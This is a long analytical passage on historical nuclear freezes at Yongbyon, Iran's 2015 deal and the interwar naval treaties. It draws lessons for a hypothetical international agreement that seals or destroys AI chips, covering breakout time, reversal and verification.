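North Korea was in dispute with the inspectors before the first freeze. According to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011), samples taken in 1992 and 1993 indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. In May and June 1994 it removed the reactor's fuel rods without allowing measurements that would have shown how the fuel had been used. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs.

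On 21 October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants, and an international consortium would build two large light-water reactors there, a type whose plutonium is much less suitable for bombs. North Korea did not have to finish dismantling the old plants until the new reactors were complete. American and North Korean technicians packed the spent fuel rods into sealed cans, partly because the rods' metal casings corroded in water.

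The IAEA interpreted the freeze as a ban on operation and construction. The freeze covered the small reactor, the fuel plant, the reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors that North Korea was still building. Inspectors lived at the site throughout the freeze, but North Korea would not let them take samples or make some of the measurements they wanted. They could confirm that the plants were idle but could not determine how much plutonium the country already had.

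In October 2002 the American government announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make bomb material. North Korea later disputed this. On 12 December it told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes the next 19 days in detail. The agency proposed talks and listed the equipment that had to stay under the country's older safeguards agreement. North Korea replied that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States.

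On 21 December North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day they cut those at the pool holding the spent rods, and by 24 December they had opened the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. The last two inspectors, who could report each step but had no power to prevent it, left on 31 December.

North Korea said it would restart the reactor in one to two months, and American officials reported in late February 2003 that it was running. The government later announced that it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods by the end of June, six months after it cut the seals on the pool. No inspector saw the reprocessing, though North Korean officials showed Hecker a sample of plutonium metal in January 2004 and said it came from those rods.

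Other governments had six months to stop the reprocessing. The IAEA's board passed resolutions in January and February 2003 and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. But the six-party talks among North Korea, China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States did not begin until August, after the reprocessing had reportedly finished. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

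### Disabling the plants and demolishing the tower

North Korea agreed in February 2007 to shut down and seal Yongbyon again, and the IAEA confirmed the shutdown on 17 July. The inspectors found that North Korea had improved the reprocessing plant while they were away. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) mentions a new mechanical process for stripping the fuel rods' casings, new extraction columns and equipment for turning plutonium oxide into metal. The inspectors had narrower powers than under the 1992 safeguards agreement. The new arrangement did not cover accounting for nuclear material, and they had no access to the plutonium metal that the plant had made.

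A and B are in a similar position at their second signing, when each has newer equipment and material that nobody counted. North Korea had also tested a bomb by then, so the second shutdown could limit the growth of its arsenal but not prevent it from having one.

In late 2007 North Korean workers began to disable the plants under American supervision. They unloaded fuel from the reactor, cut pipes in its cooling system and took machinery out of the fuel plant. American officials hoped these steps would make a restart take about a year. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews.

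Within three months North Korea had started to reverse the work, during a dispute with Washington over how to verify its declaration of nuclear activities and over its place on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. In September it had inspectors remove their seals from the reprocessing plant. The United States took North Korea off the list in October, and North Korea resumed the disabling work. It had shown that it could win a concession by starting a breakout and then stop.

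The arrangement ended the following spring. The Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and on 14 April 2009 North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave. The inspectors removed the remaining seals the next day. On 25 April North Korea announced that it had begun reprocessing the reactor's latest spent fuel, and it later said it had finished by the end of August.

One of the disabling steps, unloading the reactor, had made it easier for North Korea to recover plutonium it had already produced. Unloading delayed the reactor's next run, because operators would have to refuel it first, but it also put most of the fuel rods where workers could send them for reprocessing. Similarly, inspectors who moved a state's chips from scattered halls into one warehouse would slow an immediate restart but might help the owner assemble a large cluster later.

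North Korea left the reactor itself idle for four more years. When Hecker visited in November 2010, it looked dormant, and his hosts said they were maintaining it. Hecker thought they could restart it in about six months, despite the missing cooling tower. In April 2013 the government announced that it would restart the reactor, and by August satellite images showed signs of operation. Engineers cooled the reactor with river water instead of rebuilding the tower.

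More than five years passed between the demolition and the restart, but for most of that time North Korea had not decided to run the reactor. The technical delay was closer to five months. Seals alone had delayed a restart by about two months in 2003, so disabling the machinery and destroying the tower seem to have added only three or four months. At the reversal rate of 0.1 a month assumed for A and B, four extra months would make a completed breakout about a third less likely.

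| What | What happened to it | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Small reactor, first freeze | Sealed in 1994 | About 2 months |
| Small reactor, second shutdown | Sealed and partly disabled from 2007 | About 5 months from the announced restart |
| Cooling tower | Destroyed in June 2008 | Never rebuilt, since river water replaced it |
| 8,000 spent rods | Canned and sealed in the 1990s | About 6 months to separated plutonium |
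| Reprocessing plant, second shutdown | Sealed and partly disabled from 2007 | 10 days, by North Korea's account |
| Fuel plant | Decayed from 1994, partly disabled from 2007 | No new fuel by late 2010, restored later |
| Two larger reactors | Left unfinished from 1994 | Never |

The fuel plant recovered more slowly than the reactor. North Korea had moved some of its main equipment elsewhere before the 1994 freeze, and what remained was in poor condition and deteriorated further. The restarts went ahead anyway because a warehouse still held fresh fuel rods made before 1994. In 2010 Hecker estimated that these were enough for one more load. The reactor has used several loads since then, so North Korea must have resumed production. Owners of sealed chips might similarly depend on a reserve of spare parts.

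### The two reactors that nobody finished

In 1994 North Korea was building two larger reactors, a 50-megawatt one at Yongbyon and a 200-megawatt one at Taechon. If plutonium output rises in proportion to power, the first could have produced enough for about ten bombs a year and the second enough for about 40. Hecker describes the Yongbyon reactor as near completion in the mid-1990s. In December 2002 North Korea announced that it would restart construction of its power reactors, but IAEA inspectors who returned in 2007 found that it had not resumed work on either.

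A senior official at Yongbyon told Hecker in 2010 that North Korea's two unfinished reactors had become "ruined concrete structures and iron scrap". The official was complaining about the 1994 agreement and had reason to exaggerate, but Hecker saw cranes dismantling the 50-megawatt reactor and thought the description fair. Eight years of neglect under the agreement apparently removed far more potential output than demolishing the cooling tower did.

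Decay may not have been the whole cause. The graphite for the 50-megawatt reactor's core and the cores for its fuel rods were still in storage in 2007. North Korea might have rebuilt the rest if it had wanted the reactor badly enough. By 2003 it had plutonium from the old rods and was probably working on enrichment, so a large and conspicuous reactor may no longer have been worth the money.

North Korea might also have taken much longer to finish the reactors than it hoped. It began building a small light-water reactor at Yongbyon in July 2010 and told Hecker that it would run in 2012, but IAEA (2023) did not report signs of a chain reaction there until December 2023. The comparison may be unfair, because the light-water design was new to the country's engineers, while they had already built and run a graphite reactor.

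The small reactor, by contrast, had been finished before the same eight-year freeze and took two months to restart afterwards. An agreement on AI might likewise do more lasting damage to half-built data centres and chip factories than to working chips in sealed racks. Its parties would lose capacity they had planned but did not yet have, and some might accept that more readily than destroying equipment they already had.

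### A route outside the seals

On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials took Hecker and two colleagues into a renovated building at the fuel plant. Hecker had expected a few small groups of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He found 2,000 of them and a modern control room. The officials said the enrichment plant was running and they had started building it in April 2009, just after the inspectors left. Hecker had visited the same building during the disabling work, when it housed equipment for making reactor fuel.

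The IAEA also dates the construction of the centrifuge hall to the period after the inspectors left, so they had not missed a finished hall. But 19 months is very little time for a country starting from nothing. Hecker noted that Iran had taken about 20 years to buy, build and operate centrifuges on that scale. He believed that North Korea had begun its programme decades before and sped it up in the 1990s. The IAEA found that the layout broadly matched a plan circulated by a clandestine supply network. It also judged that a cylinder of uranium gas shipped to Libya in 2001 had very probably come from North Korea, which implies that the country was already processing uranium in secret during the first freeze.

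The hall could make fuel for a power reactor, as the officials claimed. Hecker calculated that if North Korea rearranged the centrifuges, they could produce up to 40 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two simple weapons. That would match or exceed the small reactor's output without using the reactor, the spent fuel or the reprocessing plant. Hecker worried most about a second plant elsewhere, since nobody outside had noticed this one being built at a site that many governments were watching.

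The seals and the demolition had applied only to plutonium, so they became less valuable once North Korea could enrich uranium, just as destroying declared chips is less valuable if a state has hidden others. They kept some value because plutonium was, in Hecker's view, better suited to the compact bombs that fit on missiles. North Korea may also have found the cooling tower easier to give up because it was developing another route to a bomb, which suggests that a state that offers to destroy something may no longer need it.

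The undeclared route also helped to break the first agreement. When the United States confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, the plutonium freeze was still working. Washington had good reason to object to a programme that defeated the purpose of the agreement. However, the dispute ended the freeze, and North Korea had extracted plutonium from the rods by mid-2003, more than seven years before it showed anyone a centrifuge hall. If parties to a chip agreement found evidence of a secret site, they would face the same decision, and might do better to keep the seals in place while they argued about it.

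### Years gained and an option kept

The best argument for the first freeze is that it limited how much plutonium North Korea made. At Hecker's rate, the small reactor might have produced about eight bombs' worth over those eight years. In 2010 Hecker estimated the country's stock of plutonium at 24 to 42 kilograms, enough for four to eight primitive bombs. So the freeze may have prevented the production of about as much plutonium as North Korea had accumulated by 2010, even without counting the two larger reactors. It also kept the 1994 rods out of the reprocessing plant until 2003.

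In early 2003, as North Korea was taking those rods back out of their cans, Wolfsthal's *Getting Back to Go* argued for restoring the freeze. Critics of such arrangements reply that North Korea gave up almost nothing it could not take back. The rods, the reactor and the reprocessing plant were all still there when it wanted them. Carlson, writing for the North Korea website 38 North, treats a freeze as only the first step, to be followed by a permanent halt and by disabling and dismantling the plants. The Agreed Framework had a similar sequence on paper, but it tied dismantlement to new reactors that were due by 2003. The consortium building them had done only civil engineering work when it cancelled them in 2006.

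Both views fit the record, and which is right depends on what else North Korea would have accepted. Storing the rods at Yongbyon was a serious mistake if North Korea would have sent them abroad in 1994, but nothing it did that year suggests it would have. It had just unloaded them in defiance of the IAEA and the Security Council. Without the freeze, it would probably have reprocessed them in 1994 or 1995. The freeze therefore delayed reprocessing by about eight years, though the delay was useful only insofar as governments took advantage of it, and North Korea was also working on enrichment during that time.

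The second shutdown achieved much less. North Korea already had bombs, and inspectors were present for only 21 months. At Hecker's rate, the reactor would have made less than two bombs' worth of plutonium in that time. It stayed off for six years, until 2013, but no agreement required this after April 2009, so crediting the agreement with all six years would exaggerate its effect.

None of North Korea's neighbours responded by starting a weapons programme. South Korea and Japan could have but did not, probably in large part because the United States had promised to defend them. In Granovetter's terms, the alliances raised their thresholds. A state facing an AI breakout could rely on an ally in the same way only if the ally kept enough chips to respond and would share what it built with those chips.

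### Yongbyon in late 2026

The small reactor is still in use after more than 40 years. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said on 18 November 2026 that it was probably in its seventh operating cycle and that the light-water reactor had been running again since the end of April, according to Birchall's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices "Serious Concern" As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the reprocessing plant separated four to six kilograms of plutonium in its 2025 campaign.

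The reactor has also stopped without any agreement. Janes' *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA* reports that the IAEA saw no sign of operation from early December 2018 until July 2021. That pause was longer than the inspected part of the second shutdown. Outsiders could not tell whether repairs, politics or a lack of fuel caused it.

Enrichment has grown far more than plutonium production. North Korean leader Kim Jong Un visited a new plant at Yongbyon in June 2026. VERTIC, a British organisation that studies treaty verification, estimates that this plant and the older ones can together produce about 375 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is more than nine times what Hecker calculated for the hall he saw in 2010. Since then North Korea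 has enlarged that original plant again, finishing the outside of an extension by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

No inspector has entered North Korea since April 2009. The IAEA monitors Yongbyon through satellite images and open sources, which can show steam, warm water and new roofs. They reveal much less about the machinery inside, and Open Nuclear Network (2026) describes the machinery's condition and maintenance as poorly documented outside the country. If North Korea agreed to a third freeze, inspectors would first have to work out what it had built in their absence.

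## Iran's stored centrifuges and its disabled reactor

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed to store some of its nuclear equipment, disable some and give up nearly all its enriched uranium. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Because Iran accepted all three measures at the same time, they can be compared more directly than the two shutdowns at Yongbyon, which were 13 years apart. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to restart in 2019. When the parties tried to restore the agreement in 2021, they argued over whether Iran should store or destroy its newest centrifuges.

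### Storage, concrete and shipment abroad

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges, linked in groups called cascades, raise that share. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while bombs use uranium enriched to about 90%. Iran had nearly finished a reactor at Arak that would have produced enough plutonium for weapons, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

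Davenport reports in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* that Iran had more than 16,000 centrifuges at Natanz, its main plant. Iran kept 5,060 IR-1s, its oldest model, operating there. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts more than 13,000 surplus machines across all of Iran's plants, about two-thirds of the total. Iran stored most of them in another hall at Natanz, where inspectors monitored them continuously. The stored machines included all of Iran's IR-2ms, a more advanced model, and a cascade of 164 IR-4s. At Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, Iran removed the uranium but left 1,044 IR-1s in place.

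Iran went further with the reactor at Arak. It removed the calandria, the vessel that would have held the fuel, and filled its openings with concrete. IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirms that the calandria could not be used again for a nuclear purpose. But Iran kept the fuel it had already made for the reactor, and put it in monitored storage. Iran also disabled one cascade at the Natanz pilot plant by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes.

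Most of Iran's enriched uranium left the country, in shipments totaling 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017). Iran could keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%.

The agreement also covered centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors counted Iran's stock of rotor tubes and bellows, the hardest parts to make, and monitored the equipment that produced them. Iran could still test small numbers of advanced centrifuges, so its engineers kept learning while most of the machines were in storage.

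### The estimate of one year

American officials judged the agreement by "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time is shorter than the window in the chip examples because it leaves out building the bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Last Chance to Restore Compliance with the 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal* (2022) estimates that this work would take another one to two years but would be harder to detect and disrupt.

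Before the agreement, the official estimate of Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran limited to 6,000 centrifuges in draft nuclear accord, AP reports*. The Obama administration wanted a breakout time of at least a year for ten years. That figure depended on the combined limits on the number and type of centrifuges, the level of enrichment and the size of the uranium stock. A state with less enriched uranium has more enrichment left to do after it breaks out, so shipping uranium abroad lengthened the estimate even though Iran still had the stored centrifuges.

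Critics doubted that breakout would take Iran a year with so many centrifuges in storage. The Tower, an outlet hostile to the agreement, quoted David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security as saying that Iran should ideally destroy its surplus centrifuges, because it could otherwise reinstall them and cut its breakout time to far less than a year. Nobody had yet seen how quickly Iran could reinstall them, so his warning was untested.

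### Iran's stepwise return

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal, then broke them in stages to press the remaining parties for the economic benefits it had expected. In mid-2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment, steps it could have undone by diluting the excess uranium or shipping it out.

Iran began putting its stored centrifuges back into use in autumn 2019. On 7 September it told the IAEA that it would install more advanced centrifuges at the pilot plant. By early November it had taken a cascade of 164 IR-2ms and another of 164 IR-4s out of storage, and both were producing enriched uranium, according to *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) by FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the agreement.

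Fordow, where the centrifuges had never left their positions, restarted much faster. The IAEA (2019) describes a letter of 5 November in which Iran asked inspectors to be at the plant the next day. Iran brought uranium in on 6 November, and MTV Lebanon's *Iran launches nuclear enrichment at underground Fordow plant, IAEA confirms* reports that it began enriching on 9 November.

In January 2020 Iran announced that the agreement's limits no longer bound it. That December it told the IAEA that it would add three cascades of IR-2ms to the underground halls at Natanz (IAEA, 2020). Murphy's *Iran Deepens Breach of Nuclear Deal at Underground Enrichment Site* (2021) reports that the first was running two months later. Shafaq News' *Iran installed advanced enriching machines in Natanz, IAEA says* (2021) reports that Iran was feeding uranium into the last by 31 March. Each cascade had up to 174 machines,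 so Iran installed a little over four a day. The machines could all have come from storage, since Natanz had about 1,000 IR-2ms before the agreement.

| What | Treatment under the agreement | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow | Left in place without uranium | 4 days after Iran's letter |
| 164 IR-2ms and 164 IR-4s | Stored at Natanz | About 2 months after notice |
| Three further IR-2m cascades | Probably stored at Natanz | 2 months for the first, under 4 for all three |
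| Enriched uranium | Mostly shipped abroad | Replaced by new production |
| Arak reactor vessel | Filled with concrete | No return to the original design by late 2020 |

Iran chose how quickly to reinstall the stored machines, and might have done it sooner if it had been rushing to build a bomb. The difference between Fordow and Natanz still supports distinguishing chips sealed in a working data centre from chips in a warehouse. Iran's warehouse was even in the same plant as the halls where it reinstalled most of the machines, with power, staff and pipework nearby.

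In November 2020 the IAEA (2020) reported that Iran was not building Arak to its original design and that the old fuel was still in storage. The reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed it in June 2025. Iran had agreed to redesign it with foreign help, and by then Iran could get to a bomb faster through enrichment. Iran may therefore have left the concrete in place because it no longer needed the reactor. To restore the old design, Iran would have had to make a new vessel, whereas it only had to reconnect the stored centrifuges.

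### How much storage contributed

By the end of May 2022, Iran's enrichment capacity was nearly three times what the agreement had allowed. FDD put the permitted level at about 4,550 separative work units a year, or 0.9 per IR-1 centrifuge, so Iran had added perhaps 9,000 units a year. The 1,044 machines at Fordow and about 1,000 additional IR-1s at Natanz would account for only a fifth of that increase.

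Advanced machines supplied the rest. The Arms Control Association counted about 1,000 IR-2ms, 500 IR-4s and 500 IR-6s. The IR-2ms and 164 of the IR-4s could have come from storage, but Iran must have built the other 800 or so, including nearly all the IR-6s. These 800 made up about two-fifths of the advanced machines and a larger share of their enrichment capacity, because an IR-6 enriches more than the older models.

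Storage thus mattered most in the first two years. If Iran had destroyed the stored advanced machines in 2016, it would have had to make about 1,160 replacements. At the rate it built its other advanced machines between late 2019 and mid-2022, this would have taken nearly four years, though that is probably an overestimate, because Iran could have worked faster if it had needed to. Destroying the stored IR-1s would have mattered much less, since Iran had returned only about a tenth of them to service as additional machines.

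Stored centrifuges can also replace damaged ones. An explosion and power failure damaged Natanz in April 2021, and some reports claimed that nine-tenths of its centrifuges were unusable. By November the plant had almost as many working IR-1 and IR-2m cascades as before, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). Iran had not been making IR-1s when the agreement took effect because it already had hundreds of spares, and it may well have used the stored ones for repairs. A state could likewise use sealed chips to replace running chips that a rival had sabotaged.

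Breakout time depended more on uranium than on centrifuges. Iran had sent its old stock away, but after the sabotage of April 2021 it began enriching new uranium to 60%. By May 2022 it had 43 kilograms at that level, enough for one bomb after a little more enrichment, and breakout time had fallen below ten days. Removing the original stock had delayed Iran but could not stop it from making more once its centrifuges were running without limits.

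Iran's research also shortened the breakout time that any second agreement could achieve. The Arms Control Association estimated in July 2022 that restoring the 2015 limits would give a breakout time of about six months, compared with more than a year the first time, because Iran had learned to build and run better centrifuges. In the chip example, destroying the chips also caused less than half as much delay under the second agreement as under the first, but the reason was that factories were already running.

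### The dispute over the newest centrifuges

Talks on restoring the agreement opened in Vienna in April 2021. The American and European negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time to be at least a year again, according to Axios' *Vienna nuclear talks hit a snag over Iran's centrifuges* (2021). If the 2015 limits could no longer provide that, they needed stricter terms for the advanced centrifuges. The negotiators had to decide whether Iran could keep using them and, if not, whether to store them in Iran or send them abroad.

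Mehdi, writing for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reported that the Western side insisted on destroying the newly installed machines and that Iran refused. Press TV (2021), an Iranian state broadcaster, also reported an American demand for destruction and complained that it went beyond Iran's commitments. Iran had indeed stored such machines under the 2015 terms, but Press TV had an interest in making the Americans look unreasonable. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and Axios mentioned removal and storage but not destruction.

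Better evidence came in December, when Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, publicly named three options: sending the centrifuges abroad, destroying them, or keeping them in Iran under IAEA seal (Sinaiee 2021, *Russian Envoy Opens Lid On Iran Nuclear Talks*). Two weeks earlier, European diplomats had called the machines a crucial sticking point (Prentis 2021, *European diplomats*). Destruction was therefore under discussion, though it is unclear how firmly any Western government insisted on it.

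*Using ‘technical guarantees’ to restore and sustain the Iran nuclear deal* (Batmanghelidj, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) explains why Iranian officials distrusted American commitments and wanted what they called "objective guarantees". President Trump had left the agreement while Iran was complying. President Biden could promise to stay, but his successor might leave again, and the International Court of Justice could not enforce a ruling against the United States. The paper proposes joint economic projects as a physical guarantee and does not argue for keeping centrifuges.

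Two reports from 2022 connect the guarantee more directly to nuclear equipment. Diplomats told The Jerusalem Post that the United States could not promise to stay in the agreement, and that Iran might accept a right to return to 60% enrichment if the United States broke it. In August an unnamed Iranian source described as "a kind of guarantee" a plan under discussion in which Iran would shut down its surplus centrifuges but keep their mountings, so that it could rebuild in less than a year if the United States left. Iran's government would not confirm the details.

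This is fairly direct evidence that a party expecting another collapse will resist destruction. It does not show that fear of collapse was the only reason, because Iran had opposed destroying its centrifuges even before the first agreement. The machines were expensive, and the government had presented domestic enrichment as a national right. After 2018, it could also argue that it had kept its side of the bargain and lost the benefits anyway.

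Stored centrifuges had also failed to deter the first American exit. Trump withdrew in May 2018 even though Iran had more than 13,000 of them and had shown for years that it knew how to use them. Those machines were mostly old, and Iran may have thought that better ones would make a future president more cautious. Even if they did not, Iran could use them to recover its bargaining position quickly. A president could restore sanctions with a signature, while Iran would need years to replace a large stock of advanced centrifuges if they were destroyed. If they were stored instead, each side could reverse its concessions within weeks or months.

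The other governments had to treat the stored centrifuges as a danger, because if Iran could use them to rebuild within a year after an American exit, it could do the same if it decided to cheat. Custody abroad might have satisfied both sides if the host had promised to return the centrifuges after an American violation. But Iran would then have had to trust the host, which the United States would have tried to influence.

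The talks probably failed for reasons other than the centrifuge dispute. By July 2022, according to the Arms Control Association, the main unresolved issues were guaranteed economic benefits and American sanctions on Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The parties never reached a second agreement, so nobody learned whether sealed centrifuges would have kept the United States in it.

### Knowledge lost before the bombing

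Inspectors began to lose track of Iran's centrifuges long before the bombing of the main plants. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the agreement's additional monitoring rules but let some cameras keep recording. That June an attack on a workshop at Karaj, which made centrifuge parts, destroyed one camera and damaged another. Iran blamed Israel. It later showed inspectors the cameras but not the footage from the destroyed one. Murphy, Hafezi and colleagues reported Western fears that Iran had hidden important parts. In June 2022 Iran disconnected another 27 cameras.

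*How the MOU's Nuclear Status Quo Negates a Good Iran Deal*, by the American advocacy group JINSA, blames the 2015 agreement for failing to establish a baseline inventory of centrifuges. That conflicts with the IAEA's 2016 report that inspectors had counted and numbered the rotor tubes and bellows. The count became unreliable after the agreement broke down, when Iran made new parts without full monitoring.

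Inspectors still had a good estimate of the uranium. They calculated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Israel began bombing that day, and the United States joined later. The attacks hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

On 12 June, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but the bombing prevented them. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in or whether it holds nuclear material.

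### Sanctions, a second war and the search for uranium

Britain, France and Germany invoked the 2015 agreement's "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and United Nations sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China did not recognise the decision. The agreement had in effect stored the sanctions as well as the centrifuges, because the Europeans could restore the sanctions without a new Security Council vote that Russia or China might veto.

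In February 2026 American negotiators demanded that Iran dismantle its facilities at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, hand over its uranium and accept limits with no expiry date. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports that Iran refused to destroy the sites or send the uranium abroad. Iran offered instead to pause enrichment for some years or to enrich only to very low levels. The talks ended without a deal, and a second war began on 28 February, in which American and Israeli forces again struck nuclear sites.

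The known cascades are probably wrecked or buried. In November 2026 Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the IAEA's Rafael Grossi had seen no sign in October that Iran was repairing or rebuilding its damaged plants. The strikes therefore seem to have stopped enrichment at the declared sites for well over a year. Israel and the United States did this without Iran's consent. Destroying the equipment by agreement would have required that consent, which Iran had refused to give.

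Inspectors did not find out what survived. The IAEA withdrew them by late June 2025 and has since had access only to the Bushehr power plant. In its report of 13 November 2026, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) correctly notes that this failure of verification does not prove diversion. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, but Iran's deputy foreign minister says inspectors cannot enter the damaged sites until the war permanently ends and Iran's conditions are met.

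After the Arak vessel was filled with concrete, inspectors could examine it and confirm that it was unusable. They cannot check a centrifuge this way if it is buried under a collapsed roof, or if Iran may have moved it before the bombing. An attack also gives the owner a reason to keep inspectors out, because their findings could help an enemy choose its next targets. The Washington Institute warns that a government that has lost its programme in an attack is less likely to cooperate willingly with verification.

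Storage did not protect Iran's centrifuges either. JINSA reports that air strikes hit known storage and manufacturing sites at Natanz, Karaj, Tehran and Isfahan. Iran had expected such attacks and moved a centrifuge workshop underground in 2022, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Confirms Centrifuge Workshop Moved to Underground Site* describes. A state that kept chips in case the agreement collapsed might likewise want to hide or bury some of them.

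The draft by Scher and colleagues permits an attack on a violator's chips as a last resort. Such an attack would probably leave the same uncertainty, since trucks could carry thousands of chips out of a data centre beforehand. If A bombed B's data centres and B then expelled the inspectors, A would know that B had fewer chips than before, but not whether B still had enough for a forbidden run.

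## Scrapped battleships under the naval treaties, 1922 to 1941

The main case of rivals agreeing to destroy large parts of their arsenals is from the 1920s, when the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped dozens of battleships and stopped building new ones. The agreement expired at the end of 1936, and all three began building battleships again within a year. By contrast, bombing destroyed much of Iran's equipment without its consent, and North Korea agreed to demolish little more than a cooling tower.

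The agreement centred on capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers), which governments then treated as the main measure of naval power. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), written for the US Navy, explains that voters in the victorious democracies blamed earlier arms races for the First World War and did not want to pay for another arms race. The American economy had also fallen into a deep recession.

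### What each navy gave up

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing to scrap specific ships and build no new capital ships for ten years. According to a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand, the United States would scrap 15 capital ships under construction, on which it had already spent $330 million, and 15 old battleships. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships that the American, British and Japanese navies would scrap or abandon, leaving them with 50.

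The treaty they signed on 6 February 1922 was slightly milder. The United States could finish two of its 15 new ships and turn two more into aircraft carriers, which left 11 unfinished ships to destroy. In return for finishing two, it gave up two more old battleships.

| | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Later ceiling (tons) | Old ships to scrap | New or unfinished ships to scrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
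| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 17 | 11 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 24 | 0 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 10 | 2 |

The last two British and Japanese figures come from an American count in Utah Digital Newspapers' *Turning Battleships Into Scrap-Heaps*. The ceilings allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. France and Italy also signed and had lower ceilings, but they had nothing to scrap at first.

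The treaty took effect only in August 1923. By then Britain had disabled 18 of its old ships and sold 17, and Japan had taken the guns off nine. American orders to scrap roughly 750,000 tons went out on the day of ratification. Britain had destroyed ships before any country was bound to do the same. B was in the same position in the chip example, where it was dangerous. Britain could take that risk because the ships were old and it still had the largest fleet.

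### How to scrap a battleship

Under the *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924), each navy had six months from the treaty taking effect to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition and aiming instruments of the ships it was giving up, along with either their side armour or their engines. Within 18 months of that date, it had to sink each ship, break it up or convert it permanently into a target. Each country could keep only one target ship at a time.

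A navy scrapping a ship had to break up its boilers, armour and hull plating, so it could not keep an empty hull to refit later. But it could take the guns ashore and store them. A treaty party at war could suspend most of its obligations, but not the ban on turning a scrapped ship back into a warship.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors, so the scrapping was not verified as destruction under a chip agreement would be. But a capital ship was about 200 metres long, and a navy could hardly pretend to have sunk one or sold it for scrap. In November 1924, for example, the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship Washington, launched three years earlier. Chips are much easier to hide, so a chip agreement could not rely on ordinary observation in the same way.

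The treaty also barred the three main powers from starting to build new capital ships for ten years from November 1921. The only exceptions were two British ships and replacements for accidental losses. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the ban through 1936. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, lists nine more ships for disposal: five British, three American and one Japanese.

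### Japan's notice and the first new battleships

The Washington Treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), would continue past 31 December 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, it objected to the ratio system and denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". Less than three years later, Japan laid down Yamato, the largest battleship ever built.

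The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), conceded in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. In a statement reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), the United States argued that nations should have equal security rather than equal armaments. The 1922 treaty was meant to provide this by freezing fortifications on many Pacific islands, which kept the United States from building up bases near Japan. But Japan still objected to a ratio that put it permanently below the United States and Britain.

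The treaty required all parties to meet within a year of any notice. They met in London in December 1935, but Japan walked out, and the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without it the following March. Somogyi and Blanton describe how Italy built battleships above the treaty limits, which encouraged France to do the same. In 1938 the American Congress authorised another aircraft carrier in response to the general building, without citing any single breakout. This escalation took years because each response required a long building programme.

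The next table compares the first new American and Japanese battleships with Hiei, the only Japanese ship on the 1930 list. The American dates come from the Naval History and Heritage Command's *North Carolina III (BB-55)*.

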